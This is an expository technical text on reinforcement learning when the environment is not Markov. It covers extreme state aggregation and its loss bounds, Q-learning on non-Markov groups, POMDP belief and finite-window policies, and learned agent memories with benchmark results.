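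*Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) describes a more general class of maps, in which an automaton determines the next state from the current state and the next observation. Once the agent has a map, it can apply Q-learning or another standard MDP method to the states.

The criterion favours any distinction that improves reward prediction enough to outweigh the complexity it adds, even if the distinction never affects a decision. With enough data, it would separate red corridors from blue ones that yield different rewards but call for the same actions.

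### Groups with similar action-values

In 2014, Hutter showed that the states don't have to form an MDP, even approximately. His method, extreme state aggregation, groups histories by their optimal action-values. It divides the range of possible values into bins of width $\varepsilon$ and assigns each history to the list of bins that its action-values fall into:

$$\phi(h) = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{Q^*(h,a)}{\varepsilon} \right\rfloor\right)_{a \in \mathcal{A}}.$$

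Two histories share a state only if their optimal values differ by less than $\varepsilon$ for every action. The observations that follow them can be completely different.

One of Hutter's examples has four observations, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and no choices to make. With $\gamma = 0.9$, histories ending in 00 or 10 have a value of 4.74, and those ending in 01 or 11 have a value of 5.26, so grouping histories by value gives two groups. These groups are not Markov, because the process always moves to the higher-value group from 10 but does so only half the time from 00. Histories ending in 00 and 10 still have the same value because 00 comes with a reward of 0.24 and 10 comes with none, which makes up for the lower chance of reaching the higher-value group from 00.

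The agent treats the groups as an MDP anyway. This surrogate MDP averages over the histories in each group:

$$p(s', r' \mid s, a) = \sum_{h:\,\phi(h)=s} B(h \mid s,a)\, \mu(s', r' \mid h, a).$$

Here $\mu(s', r' \mid h, a)$ is the true probability that action $a$ after history $h$ gives reward $r'$ and leads to a history in group $s'$. The weights $B(h \mid s,a)$ add up to 1 over the histories in group $s$. The agent finds the optimal policy for the surrogate MDP, and after each history it takes the action that policy assigns to the history's group.

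The weights could be a problem, since in practice they depend on which histories the agent happens to meet. In the example with the doors they make no difference. If a share $w$ of the "left" histories come from red corridors, the surrogate value of the left door is

$$w \times 0.9 + (1-w) \times 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9,$$

whatever $w$ is. Hutter proves that something similar holds in general.

### Why the surrogate policy works

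Let $q^*(s,a)$ be the optimal action-values in the surrogate MDP, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between $q^*(s,a)$ and $Q^*(h,a)$ for any history $h$ in group $s$. The proof bounds $\delta$ in three steps:

1. Both quantities are an expected reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value one step later. The surrogate and true values one step later differ by at most $\delta$, so $q^*(s,a)$ is within $\gamma\delta$ of the average of $Q^*(h,a)$ over the group.
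2. The action-values in a group differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so this average is within $\varepsilon$ of each of them.
3. Together these give $\delta \le \gamma\delta + \varepsilon$, and therefore $\delta \le \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

The surrogate can overrate one action by this much and underrate another by the same amount, so a single choice loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The agent may make such a choice at every step, and the discounted losses add up to at most

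$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ this is $200\varepsilon$, so bins of width 0.0005 keep the loss to at most 0.1. The argument requires only that histories in a group have similar action-values, so it holds without the Markov property.

Grouping histories that have the same best action can still produce the wrong policy. Hutter gives an example with observations 0 and 1 and an agent that maximises only its next reward. Action $\alpha$ gives a reward of 1/6 after observation 0 and 1 after observation 1, while $\beta$ gives 0 and 1/2, so $\alpha$ is always better. But $\alpha$ always leads to observation 0, whereas $\beta$ leads to either observation with equal probability. If we put both observations in one group and weight them by how often they occur in a long run of each action, $\alpha$ appears to be worth 1/6 and $\beta$ appears to be worth 1/4, so the surrogate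 policy always chooses $\beta$.

### How many states are enough

Values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the number of groups is limited. If we accept a loss of at most $\Delta$, the bound is

$$|\mathcal{S}| \le \left(\frac{2}{\Delta(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|\mathcal{A}|}.$$

(Hutter's original version has a 3 in place of the 2.) The bound holds for every environment, regardless of how many observations there are or how the environment depends on the past. With $\Delta = 0.1$, which is 1% of the maximum value, and $\gamma = 0.9$, there are 20,000 bins for each action, so 16 actions give up to $20{,}000^{16} \approx 6.6 \times 10^{68}$ states, far more than there are atoms in the Earth.

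The number of actions is in the exponent because each group fixes a value for every action. In 2020, Majeed and Hutter avoided this by breaking each action into binary decisions. An agent with 16 actions can give each one a four-bit code and choose one bit at a time. After each of the first three bits, it sees the same observation again and gets no reward. After the fourth, the environment carries out the action. The agent discounts by $\gamma^{1/4} \approx 0.974$ per bit, which keeps the discount per action at $\gamma$.

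Each group now has to fix only two action-values, one for each choice of the next bit. The discount factor is closer to 1, so the bins have to be narrower, but this costs much less than the change in the exponent saves. With $d$ bits per action (here $d = 4$), the bound is

$$|\mathcal{S}| \le \left(\frac{2\,\lceil d+1-\gamma\rceil^3}{\gamma\,\Delta\,(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{2 \times 5^3}{0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.001}\right)^2 \approx 7.7 \times 10^{12}.$$

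An agent that entered a new state every microsecond would get through that many in about 90 days.

Hutter had hoped to do better by grouping histories that have the same best action and similar optimal values, ignoring the values of the other actions. This works if the optimal values in each group are exactly equal. But as Majeed and Hutter reported in 2021, Jan Leike found a counterexample when they are only approximately equal. Small errors can lead the surrogate policy to choose an action that is nearly as good as the best one after some histories but much worse after others.

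Majeed and Hutter solved this by also requiring the histories in a group to have the same set of nearly optimal actions. The surrogate policy can then choose the wrong action only from this set, so its mistakes are small. For the same loss of 0.1, the bounds are:

| What histories in a group share | 16 actions | Binary decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Values of all actions, approximately | $6.6 \times 10^{68}$ | $7.7 \times 10^{12}$ |
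| Optimal value approximately, best action, set of nearly optimal actions | $1.9 \times 10^{10}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{7}$ |

These are upper limits, and a particular environment may need far fewer states.

### What the map has to know

The bounds apply even to environments that no agent can learn. In the hidden string of coin tosses, the agent earns 1 whenever its action matches the next bit. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the matching action always has a value of 10 and the other action a value of 9. All histories therefore fall into two groups, those where the next bit is 0 and those where it is 1. A policy that takes the matching action in each group earns every reward.

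The agent can't use this policy, because it would need to know the next bit to tell which group its history is in. The map contains all the information that makes the environment hard. The theorem shows that a small set of states exists, but not that an agent can find out which state it is in.

Hutter himself points out that his map depends on $Q^*$, and that an agent that knew $Q^*$ could just take the action with the highest value. He argues that the theorem is still useful if an agent has a rich class of candidate maps and a way to find a good one. Such an agent doesn't need to check that the resulting states are Markov.

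An agent may need a large memory even when there are few states. In the delayed-copy environment, where the agent has to repeat the bit from step $t/2$, histories fall into only three groups: odd steps, even steps where the answer is 0, and even steps where the answer is 1. But the agent needs a memory that grows without limit to determine which group the current history belongs to.

### Learning when the map is given

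An agent that is given a suitable map can estimate the surrogate MDP by counting how often each action in each state leads to each reward and next state. Hutter proves that these estimates become accurate if the observed frequencies obey a law of large numbers and the agent keeps trying every action in every state on a share of steps that doesn't shrink to zero. The weights $B$ then reflect the agent's behaviour, which is allowed because the loss bound holds for any weights.

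These conditions exclude environments with traps. In the heaven-and-hell problem, the history before the irreversible first choice has different action-values from every later history, so it is alone in its group. Even with the correct map, the agent can't use what it learned there, because it never visits that group again.

Q-learning also works on suitable groups, without estimating the surrogate. Majeed and Hutter proved this in 2018, and Majeed gives the proof in his thesis. It requires the following:

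- The agent has the map, and the number of states is finite.
- All histories in a group have exactly the same optimal value for each action.
- The agent can keep returning to every state, and it tries every action there infinitely often.
- Rewards are bounded, and the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum.

In an MDP, the expected target of a Q-learning update (the reward plus $\gamma$ times the highest entry for the next state) depends only on the state $s$, the action $a$ and the current table. In a non-Markov group, the expected target also depends on the history, so updates could move the same entry toward different values.

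The proof shows that updates from all the histories in a group eventually move their shared table entry towards the same value. If the table already contained the optimal values, the expected target after any history $h$ in the group would be $Q^*(h,a)$, which is the same for the whole group. Otherwise, the error in the expected target is at most $\gamma$ times the largest error in the table. The random errors in individual targets average out over many updates.

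At the doors, a red corridor gives a target of 0.9 immediately. A blue corridor gives no immediate reward, so its target is 0.9 times the entry for the state where the agent waits for its reward. Once that entry reaches 1, both targets are 0.9.

*Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) gives conditions under which Q-learning converges in ergodic environments that are not Markov, but the resulting policy may still be poor. If the map ignored the sign and both signs were equally common, the entries for both doors would settle at 0.45, and the agent would choose the wrong door half the time.

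### A process with three states

Majeed tested the theorem on a process that depends on its whole history. At each step the agent enters one of two keys, $x$ or $y$, and the environment accepts or rejects it. The map keeps only the number of rejections since the last acceptance, up to two:

| State | Recent history | Right key | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start, or last key accepted | $x$ | 3 |
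| 1 | One rejection | $x$ | 1 |
| 2 | Two or more rejections in a row | $y$ | 0 |

The environment always rejects the wrong key. It accepts the right key with a probability equal to the share of keys it has accepted so far, with a minimum of 1%. The chance of moving from one state to another therefore depends on the whole history, and no finite set of hidden states describes the process.

The rewards also depend on the whole history, in a way that keeps the action-values the same when the probabilities change. In state 0 with $\gamma = 0.9$, the right key gives a reward of $2.1 - 1.8p$, where $p$ is the probability of acceptance. If $p = 0.5$, the reward is 1.2 and the expected value of the next state is 2, so the action-value is $1.2 + 0.9 \times 2 = 3$. If $p = 0.1$, the reward is 1.92 and the expected value of the next state is 1.2, so the action-value is $1.92 + 0.9 \times 1.2 = 3$.

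Q-learning started from a table of zeros, and its estimates, averaged over 50 runs, reached the optimal values. The experiment confirms that Q-learning doesn't need the Markov property to find them. But Majeed chose the rewards to cancel the effect of the history exactly, so we can learn little from it about how often such groups occur in other environments.

The theorem also doesn't cover the groups in extreme state aggregation, where action-values are only approximately equal. Majeed leaves that case open, noting that Q-learning can diverge when it uses approximations and that it isn't clear which conditions would prevent this.

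### Learning the map

An agent can't judge a map just by solving its surrogate MDP, because every surrogate has an optimal policy with consistent values, even if the map puts all histories into one state. Hutter suggests comparing each map with a finer one that splits some of its states. If the split changes neither the action-values nor the best actions, the agent doesn't need it.

A map that sends all histories to one state gives both doors a value of 0.45. Splitting this state by the colour of the corridor leaves these values unchanged, so the agent can ignore the colour. Splitting it by the sign changes the values to 0.9 and 0, so the agent should keep that distinction. Hutter argues that an exhaustive search based on such comparisons would find the coarsest suitable map, given unlimited data and at least one candidate map with exactly equal action-values in each group.

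A search that considers one split at a time can miss a useful grouping. Suppose there are two independent signs, and the left door is correct if they agree and the right door if they differ. Splitting by either sign alone leaves both doors at 0.45, so neither split seems worthwhile. Only splitting by both signs reveals the correct door. With 20 such signs, a search would have about a million combinations to consider. Hutter expects any efficient search to need heuristics or strong assumptions about the candidates.

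With limited data, the agent also has to decide whether a difference in estimated values is real. The closest existing guarantees are for the BLB algorithm (Maillard, Munos and Ryabko, 2011) and its successors. These algorithms choose from a countable class of maps, and their regret over $n$ steps grows roughly like $n^{2/3}$, or $n^{1/2}$ in the best versions. But the guarantees require at least one map in the class to produce a true MDP, which is the condition that extreme state aggregation was meant to remove.

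Hutter thinks the proofs could be adapted, but he identifies two obstacles. The proofs assume that repeated outcomes of the same action in the same state are independent, which need not hold in a non-Markov group. They also concern average reward, while his theorems concern discounted reward. In 2014 he listed finding a learning algorithm with guarantees beyond MDPs as an open problem. Majeed's thesis, seven years later, develops the comparisons between maps further but presents them only as foundations for such an algorithm.

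## When a limited memory is enough

In a general environment, an agent may be unable to work out which histories it can treat alike. This is easier in a POMDP, where percepts depend on a hidden Markov state. The agent can act the same way after two histories if they leave it with the same beliefs about that state. These beliefs can still be too much to store, but under further assumptions the agent can remember far less and lose little reward.

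### Beliefs about the hidden state

An agent's belief state $b$ gives the probability of each hidden state after a given history. If the agent takes action $a$ and then observes $o$, Bayes' rule gives its new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'', a)\sum_{s} P(s'' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}.$$

Here $P$ gives the probability of moving from one hidden state to another, and $O$ gives the probability of an observation in the new state. The inner sum is the predicted probability of each new state before the observation is considered, and multiplying by $O$ shifts weight towards the states in which that observation is more likely.

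*Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses a small test problem called Probe. The hidden state starts as 1 or 2 with equal probability and stays the same at each step with probability 0.95. The agent can probe the state to get an observation that matches it with probability 0.975.

Suppose the first probe gives a 1, so the agent's belief in state 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.975. The hidden state may then switch, which lowers this to $0.975 \times 0.95 + 0.025 \times 0.05 = 0.9275$. If a second probe gives a 2, the new belief in state 1 is

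$$\frac{0.9275 \times 0.025}{0.9275 \times 0.025 + 0.0725 \times 0.975} \approx 0.247.$$

The agent now thinks state 2 is more likely, but it is less sure than if it had probed only once and seen a 2.

The belief can replace the history because it determines the probability of every percept after every action. The agent can also compute its next belief from the current one, its action and the new percept. Any plan therefore has the same expected return after two histories that lead to the same belief. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* explains that this turns the POMDP into an MDP whose states are beliefs. However, the agent must know $P$ and $O$ to compute these beliefs.

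*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version. An agent loses nothing by acting on a summary of its history if it can update the summary at each step, and if the summary and the current action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next observation. In one example, an agent balances a pole on a cart but sees only velocities. If it knows the starting positions and its measurements are exact, it can add up the velocities to work out the current positions.

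An agent in a POMDP with two hidden states can have infinitely many possible beliefs. In the two-arm problem, the hidden state is which arm is better, and the agent's belief in arm 1 is $4^D/(1+4^D)$, where $D$ is its running total of evidence. Since $D$ can be any whole number, the belief can be 0.5, 0.8, 0.941, 0.985 and so on.

### Why POMDPs are hard in general

An agent can't plan by filling in a table with one row per belief if there are infinitely many beliefs. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that planning in POMDPs is undecidable over an infinite horizon, meaning that no algorithm can tell, for every POMDP, whether some policy has a value above a given threshold. Leike and Hutter also cite a result that this question is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is limited, even if the agent's actions never change the hidden state. PSPACE-complete problems are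 among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

With discounting, an agent can get within any tolerance of the best value by searching as far as the effective horizon, but the search can still be enormous.

Learning is hard too. Jordan and Kamgarpour note that the experience an agent needs can grow exponentially even with unlimited computation. For example, the combination lock from earlier, with a code of 20 binary digits, is a POMDP with only 40 hidden states. These record whether the lock is open and, if not, how far the agent is through its current attempt and whether it has made a mistake. Yet an agent that doesn't know the code needs about 19 million steps to have a 90% chance of opening the lock.

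These are worst cases, and many POMDPs are much easier.

### Acting on the current observation alone

The simplest policy has no memory and chooses each action from the current observation. Suppose two hidden states produce the same observation. In state 1, action A gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to state 2, while action B gives no reward and leaves the agent in state 1. In state 2, B gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to state 1, while A gives no reward and leaves the agent in state 2.

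A policy that always takes the same action earns at most one reward in total. Tossing a coin at each step earns 1/2 per step on average. An agent with one bit of memory can alternate between A and B, which earns 1 at every step except perhaps the first. In 1994, Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan used a similar example to show that the best deterministic policy without memory can be far worse than a random one, and that both can be far worse than a policy with memory. Scaling up the rewards can make these losses as large as we like.

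*ALER* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact limit for tasks like the corridor with a sign at the start. If each of $K$ doors is equally likely to be correct, and the agent's memory can take $M$ different values when the agent reaches them, its chance of choosing correctly is at most $M/K$ (or 1, if $M$ is larger than $K$). With eight doors, an agent without memory succeeds at most 1/8 of the time, an agent with one bit at most 1/4, and an agent with three bits can succeed every time.

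### When a window of recent steps is enough

An agent could also remember only its last $m$ steps. This works if observers who start with different beliefs about the hidden state converge in their beliefs as they see the same actions and observations, a property called filter stability. What the agent believed when the window began then hardly matters, so it can forget everything before that.

In Probe, suppose one observer is certain that the hidden state is 1 and another is certain that it is 2. After a probe that gives a 1, they assign state 1 probabilities of 0.999 and 0.672. After a second probe that also gives a 1, the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.987.

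Suppose the two beliefs always differ by at most $(1-\rho)^n$ after $n$ shared steps, for some $\rho > 0$. (The difference is the largest gap between the probabilities that the observers give to any set of hidden states.) Jordan and Kamgarpour treat each possible window as a state of an MDP, estimate that MDP from experience and solve it. Apart from the estimation error, the resulting policy loses at most

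$$\frac{4(1-\rho)^{m-1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with the best policy that uses the whole history. They allow rewards between −1 and 1 and don't multiply returns by $1-\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ values lie between −10 and 10.

The loss shrinks exponentially as the window grows, but it can shrink very slowly. Jordan and Kamgarpour take $\rho = S\alpha\beta$ when there are $S$ hidden states, every transition has probability at least $\alpha$, and every observation has probability at least $\beta$. For Probe, $\rho = 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.025 = 0.0025$, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would require a window of about 3,300 steps.

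We can do better by working out $\rho$ for Probe directly. Because the hidden state switches with probability 0.05, the two beliefs can differ by at most $0.9^n$ after $n$ steps, whatever the observations. This gives $\rho = 0.1$ and a window of 80 steps.

Jordan and Kamgarpour's own definition of filter stability is stricter, because it requires the difference to shrink at every step. Probe doesn't satisfy it. If two observers put the probability of state 1 at 0.05 and 0.10, and a probe then gives a 1, their beliefs jump to 0.80 and 0.86, which are slightly further apart. The bound on the loss requires the difference to shrink only over the whole window.

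Long windows also make learning harder. Probe has two observations and three actions, so there are 2,592 possible windows with five observations and about $6 \times 10^{61}$ with 80. For a fixed window, Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that the amount of data needed grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ as the estimation error $\varepsilon$ shrinks, as in an ordinary MDP. Earlier analyses gave $1/\varepsilon^4$. But reducing the total error also requires a longer window, and with their constants for Probe, halving it multiplies the data needed by more than $2^{3800}$. The method works much better in practice than this bound suggests. In their simulations with windows of one to five steps, the learned policies approached the best value for each window, and every extra step raised that value.

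Other results need weaker assumptions. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) relates the loss from a finite window to filter stability, and *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (2024) proves exponential decay under conditions that also allow continuous hidden states. The bound in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control* uses the expected difference between the two beliefs, so rare observations that leave the beliefs far apart add little to it.

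A window can work even when the hidden state never changes, as in the two-arm problem. Jordan and Kamgarpour's theorem doesn't apply there, because $\alpha = 0$. But each pull gives new evidence about which arm is better, and an agent that follows the majority of its last 21 pieces of evidence chooses the worse arm only about once in a thousand steps. This takes 21 bits of memory, whereas a running total achieved about the same accuracy with four.

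A window of recent observations fails if the agent gets no new evidence and the hidden state doesn't forget its past. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (Chandak, Shah and colleagues, 2022) mentions hidden states that move in a fixed cycle. Suppose a hidden switch alternates between on and off, and the agent sees it only at step 1. The agent earns 1 each time it correctly guesses the switch's position, but it can't see its rewards until the end. Two observers who disagree about the switch's position at the start will disagree forever. An agent that sees only its recent observations is right half the time once step 1 has left its window, but an agent that stores one bit and flips it at every step is always right.

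### Summaries that the agent updates

The stored bit is an example of an agent state, a summary that the agent updates from its previous value, the last action and the new observation:

$$S_t = f(S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, O_t).$$

Windows, running totals and beliefs are all agent states. So is the internal state of a recurrent neural network such as an LSTM.

An agent can apply Q-learning to such a summary as if it were the state of an MDP. Chandak and colleagues prove that the Q-table then converges if there are finitely many agent states, the agent explores with a fixed random policy, and the process is stationary and keeps returning to every combination of agent state and action. It converges to the solution of the surrogate MDP in which each agent state is a group of histories.

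They also bound the error in this limit. Suppose that after every history, the probabilities of the next observation given only the agent state and action are within $\varepsilon$ of the probabilities given the whole history. The learned values are then within

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

of the optimal ones. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, predictions within 0.001 keep the error to 0.1, or 1% of the largest possible value. This condition is stricter than value-based grouping, which lets two histories share a state even if different observations follow them.

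*Q-Learning for Stochastic Control* objects that the condition is too strict for most POMDPs because it has to hold after every history. Filter stability often guarantees only that a summary is accurate on average.

The same paper gives an example in which a slightly better summary lowers the agent's cost. A machine is either working or broken, and a fault can break it whether or not the agent repairs it. A fault at one step continues to the next with probability 0.6. A repair costs 1, and each step with a broken machine costs 1.5. Q-learning on the machine's current condition learns to repair it whenever it is broken, at a discounted cost of about 1.66. If the agent also remembers the previous condition, it learns to wait one step after a breakdown, and the cost falls to about 1.59. Waiting helps because a machine that has only just broken probably still has the fault, so an immediate repair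 would probably fail.

### Learning what to remember

In these results, the summary is chosen before learning starts, but Kar and colleagues let the agent learn its summary and its policy together. The agent has a finite set of memory states. The function $\nu_\theta$ gives the probability of each new memory state, and $\phi_\theta$ gives the probability of each action in that memory state. Both functions depend on adjustable parameters $\theta$.

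Their main theorem says how a small change in the parameters affects the expected total reward $J$ over an episode of $H$ steps:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R_{t:H}\, \nabla_\theta\big(\log \nu_\theta(S_t \mid S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, O_t) + \log \phi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)\big)\right].$$

Here $R_{t:H}$ is the total reward from step $t$ to the end. The agent can estimate the gradient by running an episode and recording its memory states, its actions and the reward that followed. It then adjusts the parameters to make successful choices more likely, treating a change of memory as another action.

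Policy gradient methods work even if the environment depends on the whole history. The probability of an episode is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses, so its logarithm is a sum. The policy's parameters affect only the agent's terms, so the environment's terms disappear when we take the gradient. A similar theorem holds for discounted rewards without episodes.

Kar and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient over $K$ episodes of length $H$ shrinks roughly like $H^{3.5}/\sqrt{K}$. Doubling the episode length therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed for the same guarantee by 128. With suitably decreasing step sizes, the gradient tends to zero with probability 1.

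The gradient can also be zero at a poor policy. In the corridor, suppose the agent stores a random bit regardless of the sign, then picks a door at random without using the bit. A small change to what it stores has no effect, because its choice of door doesn't depend on the bit. A small change to how it picks a door doesn't help, because the bit contains no information about the sign. The gradient is therefore zero, but the agent earns only half the available reward. Random starting parameters and noisy estimates may move it away from such a point, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Kar and colleagues leave convergence to the best policy as an open problem.

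They tested the method on five problems:

- a cheese maze with 11 locations but only 7 different observations
- a hallway in which the agent sees only the walls next to it
- a medical treatment with hidden toxicity and resistance
- a machine with hidden wear
- the cart and pole with only velocities visible

The agent had between three and eight memory states. Kar and colleagues compared it with two versions of an earlier method that learns a summary by predicting what comes next. They trained every agent ten times on each problem, for a million steps per run, and tested it every 10,000 steps. Their method had better learning curves on all five problems, and the highest median of the best test results from each run.

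The second comparison uses the best of 100 tests, which is partly luck, so it somewhat favours a method whose results fluctuate, as this method's did. The experiments support learning a summary from reward over learning it from predictions, but they didn't include an ordinary LSTM, so they don't show that learning from reward is the best way to train a memory.

### How well trained agents remember

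*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* compares several kinds of memory in the Endless T-Maze, where each corridor has a new sign that replaces the old one. An agent succeeds only if it turns the correct way at every junction. The table gives the average success rate over ten training runs, each tested on 100 episodes. FFM (Fast and Forgetful Memory) stores traces of the past that fade over time.

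| Corridors | Length of each | LSTM | FFM | Transformer | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1 to 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

FFM did well when all corridors had the same length but failed when their lengths differed. It had apparently learned the timing of new signs rather than learning to replace the old sign whenever a new one appeared. The LSTM, which learns when to forget, handled both cases.

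The transformer did no better than guessing even with one corridor, although its input covered the whole episode. The paper suggests that its training was unstable because rewards were rare. Ni and colleagues' transformers remembered a sign for 1,500 steps, so the failure is more likely due to this training setup than to transformers in general.

Some agents can remember for longer than they did in training. LSTMs trained on corridors of up to five steps had some success with corridors of ten. Shchendrigin and colleagues added a set of memory slots to an LSTM, and their agent stayed successful in corridors up to three times as long as those in training. An agent in *ELMUR* (2025), which also has a separate memory, was trained by imitation on contexts of ten steps and then solved every test corridor of up to a million steps.

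Such results are possible because the agent needs to remember only one bit, however long the corridor is, but it must keep that bit almost unchanged. In Shchendrigin and colleagues' design, replacing nearly all of one memory slot can also slightly change the others. If the slot that holds the bit loses 0.1% of its content at every step, 37% of the original content remains after 1,000 steps.

Training directly on long corridors is harder. *Memo* (2025) describes a recurrent agent that had to remember a clue through a corridor of up to 10,000 steps. The agent sometimes reached the maximum reward but never kept it for three consecutive checks. To learn to store the clue, it had to trace a reward at the end back through every memory update since the start.

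Remembering one bit for a long time is also a limited test. Shchendrigin and colleagues therefore added to the corridor symbols that change what the sign means, for example by reversing it or cancelling the next symbol. Their agent succeeded at least 99% of the time on all five combinations they tried, but even the hardest needs only ten memory states, which fit into four bits.

In another task from *Memory Retention Is Not Enough*, an agent has to visit coloured cubes on a grid while other cubes jump to new places. With three cubes on a 5-by-5 grid, 16 bits are enough to store where every cube is and which one to visit next. All five kinds of agent, including the LSTM, failed every test episode, so the problem was learning to keep those bits up to date.
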